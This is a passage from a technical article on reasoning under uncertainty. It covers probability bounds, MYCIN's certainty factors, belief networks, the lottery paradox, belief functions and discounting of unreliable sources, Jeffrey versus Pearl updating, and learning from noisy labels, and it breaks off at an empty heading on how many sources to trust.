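These ranges are close because A is probable. When A is improbable, the two readings can differ greatly. Suppose the probability of snow tomorrow is 0.1 and trains never run in snow. As a material conditional, "if it snows, the trains will run" has a probability of 0.9, since it is false exactly when it snows. The conditional probability that the trains run given snow is 0. A doctor who says that a symptom indicates a disease 80% of the time means a conditional probability, so a program that stores her rule as a material conditional will represent it incorrectly.

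A rule with more conditions gives a wider range of probabilities for its conclusion, because the agent is less sure that all the conditions hold. Suppose B has a probability of 0.8 if A₁ and A₂ both hold, and each of these has a probability of 0.9. Both hold with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, so the probability of B lies between 0.64 and 0.84. With five such conditions it lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and with ten it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. *Degradation in Probability Logic* describes this as a general pattern in which more specific information leads to less precise conclusions.

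### Multiplication and guaranteed bounds

The simplest way to carry confidence through a chain of inferences is to multiply the confidences of the premises. In an example from *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning* (Tammet, 2020), the premises are that Tweety is a bird (confidence 0.8), that birds can fly (0.9) and that whatever can fly is fast (0.7). The conclusion that Tweety is fast then has confidence 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504.

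Tammet justifies the multiplication by treating the statements as independent. If the figures for the two rules are conditional probabilities that apply to Tweety, 0.504 is the minimum probability that he is fast, even without assuming independence. Tweety can fly with a probability of at least 0.72, and is fast with a probability of at least 0.7 times that. He might also be fast without being able to fly, so the true probability could be as high as 0.78. Independence matters when an argument needs several separate facts to be true at once, as with the ten premises above.

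*INFERNO* (Quinlan, 1982) describes a program that makes no assumption about how its premises depend on each other. For each claim, the program stores the minimum probabilities that the claim is true and that it is false. If these are 0.55 and 0.35, the claim's probability lies between 0.55 and 0.65. Whenever one of these minimums rises, the program checks every relation that involves the claim and raises other minimums where the relations require it. If A is at least 0.9 probable, and B is at least 0.8 probable given A, the program sets the minimum for B at 0.72.

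INFERNO also reasons backwards. In one of Quinlan's examples, the probability of "A and B" lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and the user then tells the program that B has a probability of 0.9. INFERNO lowers the maximum for A to 0.75, because if A were more probable, the probability of "A and B" would have to exceed 0.65. Users who know that two claims are independent can tell the program so and get narrower ranges.

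However, the ranges can become too wide to be useful. Parsons and Kubat make this complaint in *A first order logic for reasoning under uncertainty using rough sets* about Nils Nilsson's probabilistic logic, a similar system whose bounds quickly approach 0 and 1. Kurt Konolige avoided wide ranges by choosing, from all the probability assignments that fit the premises, the one that adds the least information about how the claims depend on each other. Quinlan objects that the result depends on wording. A claim the program knows nothing about gets 0.5, but it gets 0.25 if the user expresses it as a conjunction of two unknown claims. The principle of indifference has the same fault. A wide range at least shows the user that the premises do not settle the question.

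### Certainty factors and double counting

MYCIN, a medical program from the mid-1970s, diagnosed meningitis and blood infections and recommended treatment. Its developers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, attached a *certainty factor* between −1 and 1 to each of its rules. The factor represents how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a hypothesis, so it is not itself a probability. If two pieces of evidence favour the same hypothesis, with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combines them into

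x + y − xy.

Two factors of 0.6 therefore give 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84.

Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted to avoid the unrealistic independence assumptions of the probabilistic programs of their time. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains that their formula relies on such assumptions too. A positive factor x corresponds to a *likelihood ratio* of 1/(1 − x), which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Two factors of 0.6, each corresponding to a ratio of 2.5, combine to 0.84, which corresponds to 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. MYCIN's formula is thus Bayes' rule for two pieces of evidence that are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This interpretation required a new definition of the factors, because *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition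 was inconsistent with the program's formulas.

If the evidence is not independent, the formula can count it twice. In Heckerman's example, radio, television and newspaper reports all state that the Chernobyl disaster has killed thousands, and all three come from the same telephone interview. Suppose each report has a factor of 0.6. The formula gives 0.84 for two reports and 0.936 for three. An agent who started at a probability of 0.5 would move to 0.71 after one report, 0.86 after two and 0.94 after three. But if the other two outlets only repeat the interview, then once the first report is known, theirs are equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the agent should stay at 0.71. MYCIN's formula gives the same result whether or not the reports share a source, because it uses only their factors.

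### Pearl's diagnosis

The computer scientist Judea Pearl traced the fault to treating uncertain rules like rules of logic, as certainty factors do. Suppose an agent accepts the rule "if two lines are parallel, they do not meet" and learns that two lines are parallel. It can conclude that they do not meet regardless of how it learned that they are parallel, which Pearl calls *detachment*, and regardless of what else it knows, which he calls *locality*. Uncertain rules often satisfy neither principle.

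The Chernobyl reports violate detachment, since their combined force depends on where they came from. Heckerman gives another example. Mr Holmes's neighbours telephone to say they can hear his burglar alarm, which makes it more probable that the alarm went off and therefore that there has been a burglary. Holmes then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. The news makes the alarm still more probable but a burglary less probable, because the earthquake would explain the alarm. A program that applies the rule "if the alarm sounds, there has been a burglary" without regard to what made the alarm more probable will raise its confidence in a burglary when it should lower it.

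Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary does not solve the problem. If nobody had telephoned, news of an earthquake should not have changed Holmes's opinion about burglars. Whether the rule holds depends on what else he knows, which violates locality.

Heckerman and Horvitz give an example in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*. One jar holds a white and a black jelly bean, a second holds two white ones and a third holds two black ones. Somebody picks a jar at random, draws a bean, puts it back and draws again from the same jar. If the first bean is black, the probability that it came from the mixed jar remains 1/3. But if the first bean is white and the second is black, the second bean raises that probability from 1/3 to 1, because only the mixed jar holds both colors. No single certainty factor for "a black bean indicates the mixed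 jar" can be right in both cases.

As a remedy, Heckerman and Horvitz recommend a *belief network*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to any other that it directly influences, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given the variables that influence it. In Holmes's network, burglary and earthquake both point to the alarm, and the alarm points to the telephone call. Someone has to supply the probability of an alarm for each of the four combinations of burglary and earthquake, but the correct changes in confidence then follow from Bayes' rule. The Chernobyl network needs a variable for the interview, with arrows to the three reports.

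Tammet suggests a correction that needs less computation, for programs that lack such a network. When two lines of reasoning reach the same conclusion, the program checks how many premises they share. If they share none and the premises are independent overall, it combines the two confidences by the formula x + y − xy. If they use exactly the same premises, it keeps the higher confidence. For cases in between, it uses a formula that gives a value between these two results. Tammet admits that this intermediate formula is ad hoc, but the correction would prevent the worst double counting as long as the program recorded the common source as a premise.

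### The weakest-link rule

In *possibilistic logic*, an agent gives each case a degree from 0, for impossible, to 1, for entirely unsurprising, and at least one case must get 1. The *possibility* of a claim is the highest degree among the cases in which it is true. Its *necessity* is 1 minus the possibility that it is false. Suppose an agent gives degree 1 to John's having two children, 0.5 to three, 0.2 to one and 0 to every other number. The necessity of "at least two" is then 0.8, because the least surprising exception, one child, has degree 0.2. The necessity of "at most two" is 0.5, because three children has degree 0.5.

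Together, these two claims imply that John has exactly two children, a conclusion whose necessity is also 0.5. In general, the necessity of a valid argument's conclusion is at least that of its weakest premise. The conclusion can be false only in cases where some premise is false, and none of those cases has a higher degree than the least surprising exception to the weakest premise. Doubts therefore do not accumulate, and ten premises that each have a necessity of 0.95 guarantee a conclusion with a necessity of at least 0.95.

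Taking the minimum is reasonable if the numbers only rank claims, for example by how much the agent trusts their sources. It is risky if the numbers are probabilities, because the minimum is the highest probability their conjunction can have. Quinlan criticized several programs of the time for using the minimum this way. MYCIN also took the minimum when a rule required two pieces of evidence together. The table compares the methods on the probability that all the premises are true.

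| Method | Premises at 0.9 and 0.8 | Ten premises at 0.95 | Correct when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed bounds | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.95 | always |
| Multiplication | 0.72 | about 0.60 | the premises are independent |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.95 | whenever any premise is false, so is the weakest |

An agent that does not know how its premises depend on each other should use the bounds. Multiplication gives a sensible estimate when the premises come from unrelated sources.

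### The lottery and the preface

All these methods keep a number attached to each claim. People more often accept a claim once it is probable enough and then reason from it as if it were true. The *lottery paradox*, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg devised around 1960, shows how this can lead to a contradiction. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so an agent that accepts any claim with a probability above 0.99 accepts that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which the agent knows is false. Adams's theorem explains how this can happen, because the 1,000 improbabilities of 0.001 add up to 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the conclusion any probability above zero.

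In the *preface paradox*, an author believes every statement in her book but writes in the preface that it must contain a mistake. Both beliefs seem reasonable. If the book makes 300 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all are true is only about 0.05. Unlike the lottery claims, her statements could all be true.

Three principles conflict: an agent may accept any claim that is probable enough, may accept the conjunction of any claims it accepts, and may not accept a contradiction. One response is to give up the first principle and keep only degrees of confidence. Edgington supports this response by pointing out that acceptance is too crude to explain what people do. Two sailors may both believe that there will be no storm, but one is nearly certain and puts to sea, while the other thinks a storm only slightly less likely than not and stays ashore. Degrees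 of confidence also explain why joining two accepted claims is usually harmless but joining a thousand is not, since small doubts about each claim can add up.

Kyburg gave up the second principle instead. On his view, an agent may accept, for each ticket, that it will lose without accepting that they all will. He argues that people need to accept some claims outright to reason at all. For example, a weather theory may give the probability of rain for a given air pressure, but a forecaster has only a barometer reading. She infers the pressure from the reading, accepts that value and then applies the theory. Kyburg concedes that she could in principle carry the barometer's possible error through the calculation, but he considers this laborious and unlike the way people argue.

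Other philosophers restrict which claims an agent may accept. An agent might refuse to accept any claim that belongs to a group of equally well-supported claims that cannot all be true. This resolves the lottery paradox, but it may leave the author in the preface paradox with nothing she can assert, because her statements conflict with her admission that one of them is false.

Edgington's position is the better guide to decisions, where the difference between 0.6 and 0.99 matters. Kyburg's is more practical for an agent that has to store conclusions and reuse them, provided that it keeps track of how many it combines. By Adams's theorem, a conclusion that follows from five claims accepted at 0.99 has a probability of at least 0.95, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.50 with fifty claims and to zero with a hundred.

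### Default reasoning

An agent can also use *default reasoning*, adopting a conclusion because it has no information to the contrary and withdrawing it when such information arrives. For example, people assume that Tom the bird flies until they learn that he is a penguin. Similarly, under the closed-world assumption, an agent treats an order without a recorded payment as unpaid.

Logicians call such reasoning *nonmonotonic* because an extra premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. Raymond Reiter's *default logic* of 1980 expresses a default as a rule with a condition attached, such as "if something is a bird, and nothing the agent has established rules out its flying, conclude that it can fly."

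Defaults can conflict. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are by default pacifists and Republicans are by default non-pacifists, a cautious reasoner draws no conclusion about Nixon. For penguins, most systems let "penguins cannot fly" take precedence over "birds can fly" because it is about a narrower class.

Tammet argues that confidence numbers attached to rules do not normally capture this behaviour, because there is no reason to give the rule about birds a much higher or lower number than the rule about penguins. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 birds can fly and that the other 50 are all penguins. The right confidence that a bird can fly is then 0.95 if its kind is unknown and 0 if it is a penguin. A program that reasons from "penguin" to "bird" with certainty, and then multiplies by 0.95, wrongly gives the penguin a confidence of 0.95. This is another failure of locality,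 because the rule about birds holds only while the agent knows nothing more specific. Conditional probabilities handle the case correctly, but only if someone has supplied a figure for penguins as well as one for birds.

Default rules create a practical problem, because before relying on one a program should check that nothing it can derive blocks the conclusion. That search may never end. Tammet's design checks only against what the program has already derived, so the program may give fewer answers when it has more time. The program also needs a record of which conclusions rest on which defaults. Without one, it may conclude that Tweety is fast because he can fly, and keep that conclusion even after receiving the fact that he is a penguin.

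## Reports from sources that may be ignorant or mistaken

The methods for tentative premises take an agent's confidence in each premise as given. But an agent gets many of its premises from people, documents and instruments, and has to decide how far to trust each source. Pichon, Denœux and Dubois (2012), in *Relevance and truthfulness in information correction and fusion*, distinguish two ways a source can fail. It may lack *relevance*, meaning it has no useful information about the question, or *truthfulness*, meaning it has the information but reports something else.

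A broken watch is not a relevant source for the time, because even if it happens to show the right time, nobody can tell. Pichon (2019), in *Information correction and fusion using belief functions*, contrasts it with a watch still on summer time in winter. The second watch is always wrong, but anyone who knows about the error can get the exact time by subtracting an hour.

### Keeping, discarding and reversing a report

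Suppose that a source reports that the answer lies in a set A. What the agent should conclude depends on the state of the source:

- If the source is relevant and truthful, the answer lies in A.
- If it is not relevant, the answer may be anything in the possibility set.
- If it is relevant but says the contrary of what it knows, the answer lies outside A.

How much an agent learns from reversing a report depends on how precise the report was. Pichon's main example is a sensor that classifies an aircraft as an airplane, a glider or a helicopter. Reversing "glider or helicopter" tells the agent that the aircraft is an airplane, but reversing "airplane" only tells it that the aircraft is one of the other two. On a yes-or-no question, reversing a wrong answer always gives the right one, so a source known to be always wrong is as useful as one known to be always right.

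A source can be untruthful in this sense without meaning to deceive. In *Proposition and learning of some belief function contextual correction mechanisms*, Pichon, Mercier and colleagues (2015) describe a murder with four male suspects, Eloy, Conrad, Linus and Aeneas. A witness named Jane says that the murderer had a beard. The investigator suspects Eloy and Conrad, who have beards. He then learns that each of the four men has grown a beard or shaved one off since Jane last met him. Jane's statement therefore points to Linus and Aeneas. If only Conrad and Linus had changed, it would point to Eloy and Linus, because the investigator should reverse the report only for the men about whom Jane's information is out of date.

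Reversing a report requires much more knowledge than discarding it. An agent may know that a source is often wrong without knowing why. If the source got ten out of ten yes-or-no questions wrong, ignorance is a poor explanation, since a guesser would do that only once in 1,024 tries on average. If it got five wrong, guessing is a good explanation, and a reversed answer is worth no more than the original. On a question with a hundred possible answers, even a source that knows nothing is wrong 99% of the time, and an agent learns very little about the truth from its errors. Pichon and colleagues accept that complete reversal suits only a limited number of practical situations.

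### Mass, belief and plausibility

An agent seldom knows for certain whether a source is relevant and truthful. The *theory of belief functions*, which Glenn Shafer set out in 1976, building on work by Arthur Dempster, represents this doubt with a *mass function*, which assigns weights that add up to 1 to sets of possibilities. The mass on a set is the probability that the evidence shows only that the answer is in that set.

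Suppose the aircraft sensor reports "glider or helicopter" and has a 0.1 probability of being unreliable. The agent puts a mass of 0.9 on the set {glider, helicopter} and 0.1 on the full set {airplane, glider, helicopter}. It does not have to divide the 0.9 between glider and helicopter, so it does not need the principle of indifference.

*Reliability and Dependence in the Combination of Evidence* (Pichon, 2024) recounts how Shafer explained these weights by comparing evidence to a coded message. The recipient does not know which code the sender used, but knows the chance of each code and what the message would mean under it. The mass on a set is then the chance that the message means "the answer is in this set". The simplest case is a sensor that may be faulty, which has two codes. If the sensor is working, the message means what it appears to mean, and if it is faulty, it means nothing.

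The *belief* in a claim is the total mass that implies it, and its *plausibility* is the total mass that is compatible with it. If m(A) is the mass on a set A, and C is the set of possibilities in which the claim is true, then

bel(C) = the sum of m(A) over all non-empty sets A that lie entirely within C,
pl(C) = the sum of m(A) over all sets A that have at least one member in C.

For the aircraft, this gives the following values.

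| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| glider or helicopter | 0.9 | 1 |
| glider | 0 | 1 |
| airplane | 0 | 0.1 |

The belief in "glider" is 0 because nothing in the evidence favours a glider over a helicopter. Its plausibility is 1 because there is no evidence against a glider either. The plausibility of a claim equals 1 minus the belief in its negation, and the gap between belief and plausibility measures how much the evidence leaves open. A completely ignorant agent gives every undecided claim a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. If all the mass is on single possibilities, belief and plausibility are equal and are ordinary probabilities.

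### One testimony, two calculations

Dubois, in *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*, applies mass functions to a witness who may be ignorant or lying. The witness asserts a claim E. The listener thinks that there is a probability q that the witness knows nothing and made the statement up, and a probability p that the witness lies if she does know. Three cases are possible:

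- The witness knows and tells the truth, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The evidence then shows that E is true.
- The witness knows and lies, with probability p(1 − q). The evidence then shows that E is false.
- The witness is ignorant, with probability q. The evidence then shows nothing.

If p is 0.1 and q is 0.2, the masses are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on E, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 on not-E, and 0.20 on the full possibility set. The belief in E is therefore 0.72, and the plausibility of E is 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92.

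To use Bayes' rule, a listener also needs to know the probability of E before the testimony, say 0.3, and how often an ignorant witness would assert E, say half the time.

| State of the witness | Probability before she speaks | Probability that she asserts E if E is true | Probability that she asserts E if E is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows, tells the truth | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |
| knows, lies | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
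| ignorant | 0.20 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

She asserts E with probability 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82 if it is true, and with probability 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

0.3 × 0.82 / (0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.18) = 0.246 / 0.372 ≈ 0.66.

This is lower than the belief of 0.72, even though belief may look like a minimum. It is lower because Bayes' rule also revises the listener's opinion of the witness. E was improbable to begin with, so a witness who asserts it is more likely to be lying than one who denies it. The probability that she knows and is lying rises from 0.08 to 0.15, and the probability that she knows and is telling the truth falls from 0.72 to 0.58. Dubois's calculation keeps the original values whatever she says.

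The two results differ greatly when the claim is extremely improbable. If E has a prior probability of 0.001, Bayes' rule gives about 0.005, while the belief in E is still 0.72. An agent that treated 0.72 as its final confidence would believe almost any claim from a fairly good witness.

Supporters of belief functions can answer that the prior probability is a separate piece of evidence, which the listener still has to combine with the testimony. The theory's usual method for this, Dempster's rule, gives about 0.58 when the prior is 0.3. Bayes' rule gives the same result if an ignorant witness always asserts E, but 0.79 if she never does. So the listener's confidence depends a good deal on how the witness behaves when she knows nothing, just as the right answer to the Monty Hall puzzle depends on how the host chooses a door.

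The Bayesian calculation is the better guide to what the listener should finally believe, if he has some basis for the two extra numbers. The mass function is useful for recording what the testimony contributes by itself, and he can compute it without a prior. Anyone who reports "between 0.72 and 0.92" should add that the range does not account for how probable the claim was beforehand.

### Discounting

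A source may also express uncertainty in its own report, by giving a mass function instead of a single set. Call it s, and suppose that the source has a probability α of being unreliable, in the sense that it is not relevant. With probability 1 − α the source is reliable, and each of its masses stays where it is. With probability α it is unreliable, and all its mass goes to the full possibility set. Adding the two cases gives Shafer's rule for *discounting*:

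m(A) = (1 − α) × s(A) for every set A except the full set,
m(full set) = (1 − α) × s(full set) + α.

In Pichon's example, a sensor assigns a mass of 0.8 to "airplane or glider" and 0.2 to "helicopter", and has a 0.3 probability of being unreliable. Discounting reduces the first mass to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the second to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and moves the remaining 0.30 to the full set. The belief in "helicopter" falls from 0.2 to 0.14, but its plausibility rises from 0.2 to 0.44, because an unreliable sensor's report is no reason to rule out a helicopter.

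Discounting therefore differs from lowering a probability. If an agent hears "helicopter, 0.9" from a doubtful source and reduces the figure to 0.5, it raises the probability of "not a helicopter" from 0.1 to 0.5, although it has no new reason to doubt that the object is a helicopter. Discounting weakens the support for both claims. An agent that later finds the source was reliable can undo the discounting by dividing the reduced masses by 0.7. Pichon and colleagues mention a system for reading postal addresses that both weakens and strengthens the output of its readers in this way.

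If the agent has two doubtful sources, they may fail together. In another of Pichon's examples, one sensor reports "not an airplane" and a second reports "not a glider". The probability is 0.3 that both sensors are reliable, 0.4 that only the first is, 0.1 that only the second is, and 0.2 that neither is.

| Reliable sensors | Mass | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.3 | helicopter |
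| first only | 0.4 | glider or helicopter |
| second only | 0.1 | airplane or helicopter |
| neither | 0.2 | anything |

The belief in "helicopter" is 0.3. The sensors' individual probabilities of being reliable are 0.7 and 0.4, so the belief would be 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 if their failures were independent. The difference is small here but would be large for two sensors that share a power supply. The reports in this example are compatible, and further rules are needed for sources that contradict each other.

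Finding α is the harder practical problem. Counting how often the source has been right gives the wrong number, because an ignorant source is sometimes right by luck. Dubois's witness is right 82% of the time if she guesses evenly when she is ignorant, but only 72 of those 82 points come from knowledge. An agent that set α to 0.18 would put a mass of 0.82 on her claim and none on its negation, overlooking the possibility that she lies. Pichon and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier method that estimates reliability from a table of a source's right and wrong answers. They instead choose the rates that minimize the error of the corrected reports, which requires a set of cases with known answers.

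### Widening a report

Many sources are only slightly wrong. Keeping, reversing or discarding their reports would be drastic, so an agent can instead make the reports less precise and therefore more likely to be correct. In one of Pichon's examples, a source reports how many aircraft are in an area. If the source is "approximately reliable", the agent extends the reported range by one at each end, so "5 to 7" becomes "4 to 8".

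Suppose the source is fully reliable with probability 0.6, approximately reliable with probability 0.3 and unreliable with probability 0.1. After the report "5 to 7", the agent puts 0.6 on "5 to 7", 0.3 on "4 to 8" and 0.1 on the set of all possible numbers. Its belief in "4 to 8" is then 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. If the agent could only keep or discard the report, it would have to treat an approximately reliable source as unreliable, and its belief in "4 to 8" would be only 0.6. Widening the report preserves the information that the source is seldom far off.

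Widening would also have helped in Smets's example of Alex's age, where one source reported 41 to 49, another reported 45 to 52, and Alex was 43. If the agent had allowed for an error of two years either way in the second report, it would have widened that report's range to 43–54 and correctly concluded that Alex was between 43 and 49. An allowance of one year would not have been enough, so the agent needs to know roughly how large the source's errors are as well as how common they are.

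A source may also be poor at recognizing particular answers. Mercury thermometers work only between about −38 and 356 degrees Celsius, so an agent who gets a reading near either limit should treat temperatures beyond it as possible. *Combination of belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) describes an aircraft sensor that has no category for airplanes and reports either "glider" or "helicopter". If the sensor classifies aircraft by shape, it may mistake an airplane for a glider, so the agent should widen "glider" to "airplane or glider" and leave "helicopter" unchanged. If it classifies them by material, it may mistake an airplane for a helicopter, so the agent should widen "helicopter" instead. In general, if a source is unreliable about the possibilities in a set B, the agent should replace the source's report A with "A or B". Pichon cites recent work that uses a version of this rule to merge the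 outputs of several neural networks.

### What "70% sure" can mean

Sometimes the source does report a probability, and the agent must work out what the probability refers to. Jacobs (*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, 2018) considers someone who saw an object in the dark and is only 70% sure that it is red. Suppose the object came from a box in which 10% of the objects are red.

The speaker may mean that she has taken everything into account, including the contents of the box, and that her confidence in "red" is now 0.7. Or she may be describing only what she saw, and mean that such a glimpse is 7/3 times as probable if the object is red as if it is not. In the second case, a listener who knows about the box should calculate

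0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 0.21.

The same sentence thus justifies a confidence of either 0.7 or 0.21.

*Jeffrey conditioning*, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced in 1965, handles the first meaning. It takes the new probability of a claim E as given, and adjusts everything else to fit. If the new probability of E is r, the new probability of any other claim D is

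r × P(D given E) + (1 − r) × P(D given not E).

The rule assumes that the observation has not changed the probability of D given E or given not-E, as *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) explains. The assumption fails if the speaker noticed something else that bears on D. For example, if D is the claim that the object is an apple, also seeing that it was round makes D more probable whether the object is red or green.

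Judea Pearl's method of *virtual evidence* handles the second meaning. It treats the glimpse as an event with one probability if E is true and another if E is false, and applies Bayes' rule. The Bayesian calculation for Dubois's witness did the same, treating her assertion as an event with probability 0.82 if E is true and 0.18 if E is false.

Jacobs compares the methods on a medical test. One person in a hundred has a disease. The test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. Somebody reads the result in poor light and is 80% sure it is positive. A definitely positive result would raise the probability of disease from 1% to about 15.4%, and a definitely negative one would lower it to about 0.1%. Jeffrey conditioning takes the weighted average, 0.8 × 15.4% + 0.2 × 0.1%, which is about 12%.

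For virtual evidence, the glimpse has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the patient has the disease, and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23 if not. The probability of disease is therefore

0.01 × 0.74 / (0.01 × 0.74 + 0.99 × 0.23) ≈ 3%.

The results differ by a factor of four because positive results are rare. Only about 6% of tests are positive, so after a glimpse that favours "positive" by four to one, Pearl's method gives a probability of about 20% that the result was positive. Jeffrey's method sets it at 80%. *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (2025) attributes the difference to how each method rescales the probabilities. Jeffrey's method rescales the positive and negative cases separately, which fixes their weights at 0.8 and 0.2, whereas Pearl's rescales them together. The methods would agree if half of all tests were positive, and Pearl's would give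 the higher probability of disease if more than half were.

Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence also treat a second report differently. Suppose one person says she is 70% sure of red and another says he is 40% sure. An agent that applies Jeffrey's rule to each report in turn ends up at whichever figure it heard last. An agent that uses virtual evidence reaches the same probability in either order. If the initial probability of red was 1/2, the result is 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61.

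Most authors who compare Jeffrey's rule with Pearl's method avoid saying when each is appropriate, according to *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022). Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct a view and Pearl's method to improve it, but admits that this advice is vague. A more practical test is whether the reported number already includes the prior probability. A doctor's considered diagnosis normally does, so an agent that accepts her judgement should use Jeffrey's rule. If the report only states how well the evidence fits each possibility, it does not include the prior, and the agent should use Pearl's method.

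An agent that knows the speaker's prior can convert between her final probability and the likelihood ratio of her evidence. If she started at 0.1 and ended at 0.7, her odds on red rose from 1/9 to 7/3, so what she saw must have been 21 times as probable if the object was red as if it was not. If the agent instead treated her 0.7 as a likelihood ratio of 7/3, it would apply the low prior a second time, because her 0.7 already includes it.

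Spyra (2026) proves in *Evidence or Marginal?* that the same mistake can occur inside a machine-learning model that passes probabilities from one stage to the next. He illustrates this with a small model that has two correlated inputs. Error is the largest difference between the model's probability for any event and the correct one. When the inputs carried only evidence, the median error was 0.008 with virtual evidence and 0.028 with Jeffrey's rule. When they carried a probability that already included the prior, it was 0.034 with virtual evidence and 0.008 with Jeffrey's rule. The contrast disappeared in simplified models with four or eight inputs, whose other errors were much larger, so choosing the right rule matters most when the rest of the model is accurate.

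### Imprecise and noisy training labels

A similar choice between keeping, discarding and widening a report arises in machine learning. An image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled, and some of the labels are wrong, or *noisy*. Other training sets have labels that are imprecise but correct, giving each picture several candidate labels, one of which is supposed to be right.

*Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (Lienen and Hüllermeier, 2023) turns doubtful labels of the first kind into labels of the second kind. The method relies on an earlier finding that a neural network learns the general pattern first and, at that stage, correctly classifies even most of the mislabelled pictures. Later it memorizes the wrong labels and gets worse at classifying new pictures. Its early predictions are therefore evidence about which labels are wrong.

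Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "dog". Ordinary training pushes the network to answer "dog". Lienen and Hüllermeier's method keeps "dog" but adds any other label whose predicted probability reaches a threshold. Once "cat" reaches it, the label becomes "dog or cat". The network can then divide its probability between the two in any way without penalty, as long as all the other labels together get no more than a small fixed amount. This allows training on correctly labelled pictures of cats to shift its answer towards "cat". The threshold starts high and falls during training, because the earliest predictions are the least trustworthy.

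The program could instead replace "dog" with "cat", as some other methods do. That would give a more precise label, but if the prediction was mistaken, it could turn a correct label into a wrong one. Adding "cat" avoids this risk because "dog" remains a possible label.

Lienen and Hüllermeier tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after randomizing some of the training labels. The table gives the percentage of new photographs that the network classified correctly, averaged over five runs. The third row shows a competing method that, like theirs, changes only how training penalizes errors. The fourth row shows SOP, which also estimates the error in each photograph's label and needs extra parameters to do so.

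| Training method | 25% of labels corrupted | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 79.1 | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| widened labels | 91.5 | 86.5 | 48.1 |
| a competing penalty (NCE+AUL) | 88.9 | 84.2 | 66.0 |
| estimated label errors (SOP) | 92.6 | 89.2 | 76.2 |

Widening recovered most of the lost accuracy when up to half the labels were corrupted. With half corrupted, the label sets of mislabelled pictures grew and included the true class more often, while those of correctly labelled pictures hardly changed in size. At 75%, widening did much worse than the two rival methods, and its results had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across runs. A likely reason is that widening depends on the network's predictions, which are unreliable when most of the training labels are wrong.

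The gains were also smaller on some collections with natural errors. Widening raised accuracy from 64.9% to 82.9% on the least accurate set of human labels for CIFAR-10, but only from 68.0% to 71.4% on Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing pictures from the web.

Later work has made the candidate sets harder to learn from. *Partial-label learning*, the study of training with candidate labels, usually assumes that the true label is always in the set. *Robust Partial-Label Learning by Leveraging Class Activation Values* (2025) builds its test sets by adding the wrong labels that a trained classifier rates most plausible for each picture. On four collections with ten classes each, the candidate sets contain between 5.4 and 7.0 labels on average. Such a set includes the true label but rules out only three to five of the ten classes.

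*Calibratable Disambiguation Loss for Multi-Instance Partial-Label Learning* (2025) drops the assumption that the candidate set contains the true label. Its experiments remove the true label from the candidate sets of up to half the training examples, making those imprecise labels wrong. The paper reports that its training method improves both accuracy and calibration under these conditions. Calibration matters here because a network trained as if every candidate set contained the true label will be confident in a wrong answer whenever the set excludes the right one.

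## What contradictions reveal about wrong information

True statements about the same question never contradict each other, however imprecise they are, because the true answer fits all of them. If several statements together leave no possible answer, at least one of them must be wrong. An agent can apply this test without knowing anything about its sources, but the test does not show which statements are wrong or how many.

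A contradiction is evidence of an error only if the statements are about the same thing at the same time. In an example from Perlis's *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency*, Roberta believes that John is tall and hears from Stan that John is short. They argue until they realize they mean different people. A contradiction can also arise because the world has changed, as when a shop that was open at noon is closed at midnight. An agent should rule out both explanations before it looks for an error.

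Statements that don't contradict each other can still be wrong, because errors can be compatible with each other and with the truth. In Smets's example, the two reports on Alex's age were compatible, although one of them was wrong. Sources can also give the same wrong answer. Suppose two sources each answer a question with ten options, each is right 80% of the time, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine options. If they work independently, they are both right with probability 0.64 and agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 9, or about 0.004. An answer they agree on is therefore right with probability of about 0.99. If the second source copies the first, they always agree, and their answer is right with probability only 0.8.

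Pichon treats agreement in a similar way with mass functions. Suppose that two sources report the same set of possibilities and are unreliable with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6. If their reliability is independent, both are unreliable with probability 0.18, so the set gets a mass of 0.82. If the better source is unreliable only when the other is too, the set gets a mass of 0.7, the same as from the better source alone. Pichon shows that using the *cautious rule*, a method for combining sources that may not be independent, amounts to making this second assumption whenever two such sources agree.

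### How many sources to trust

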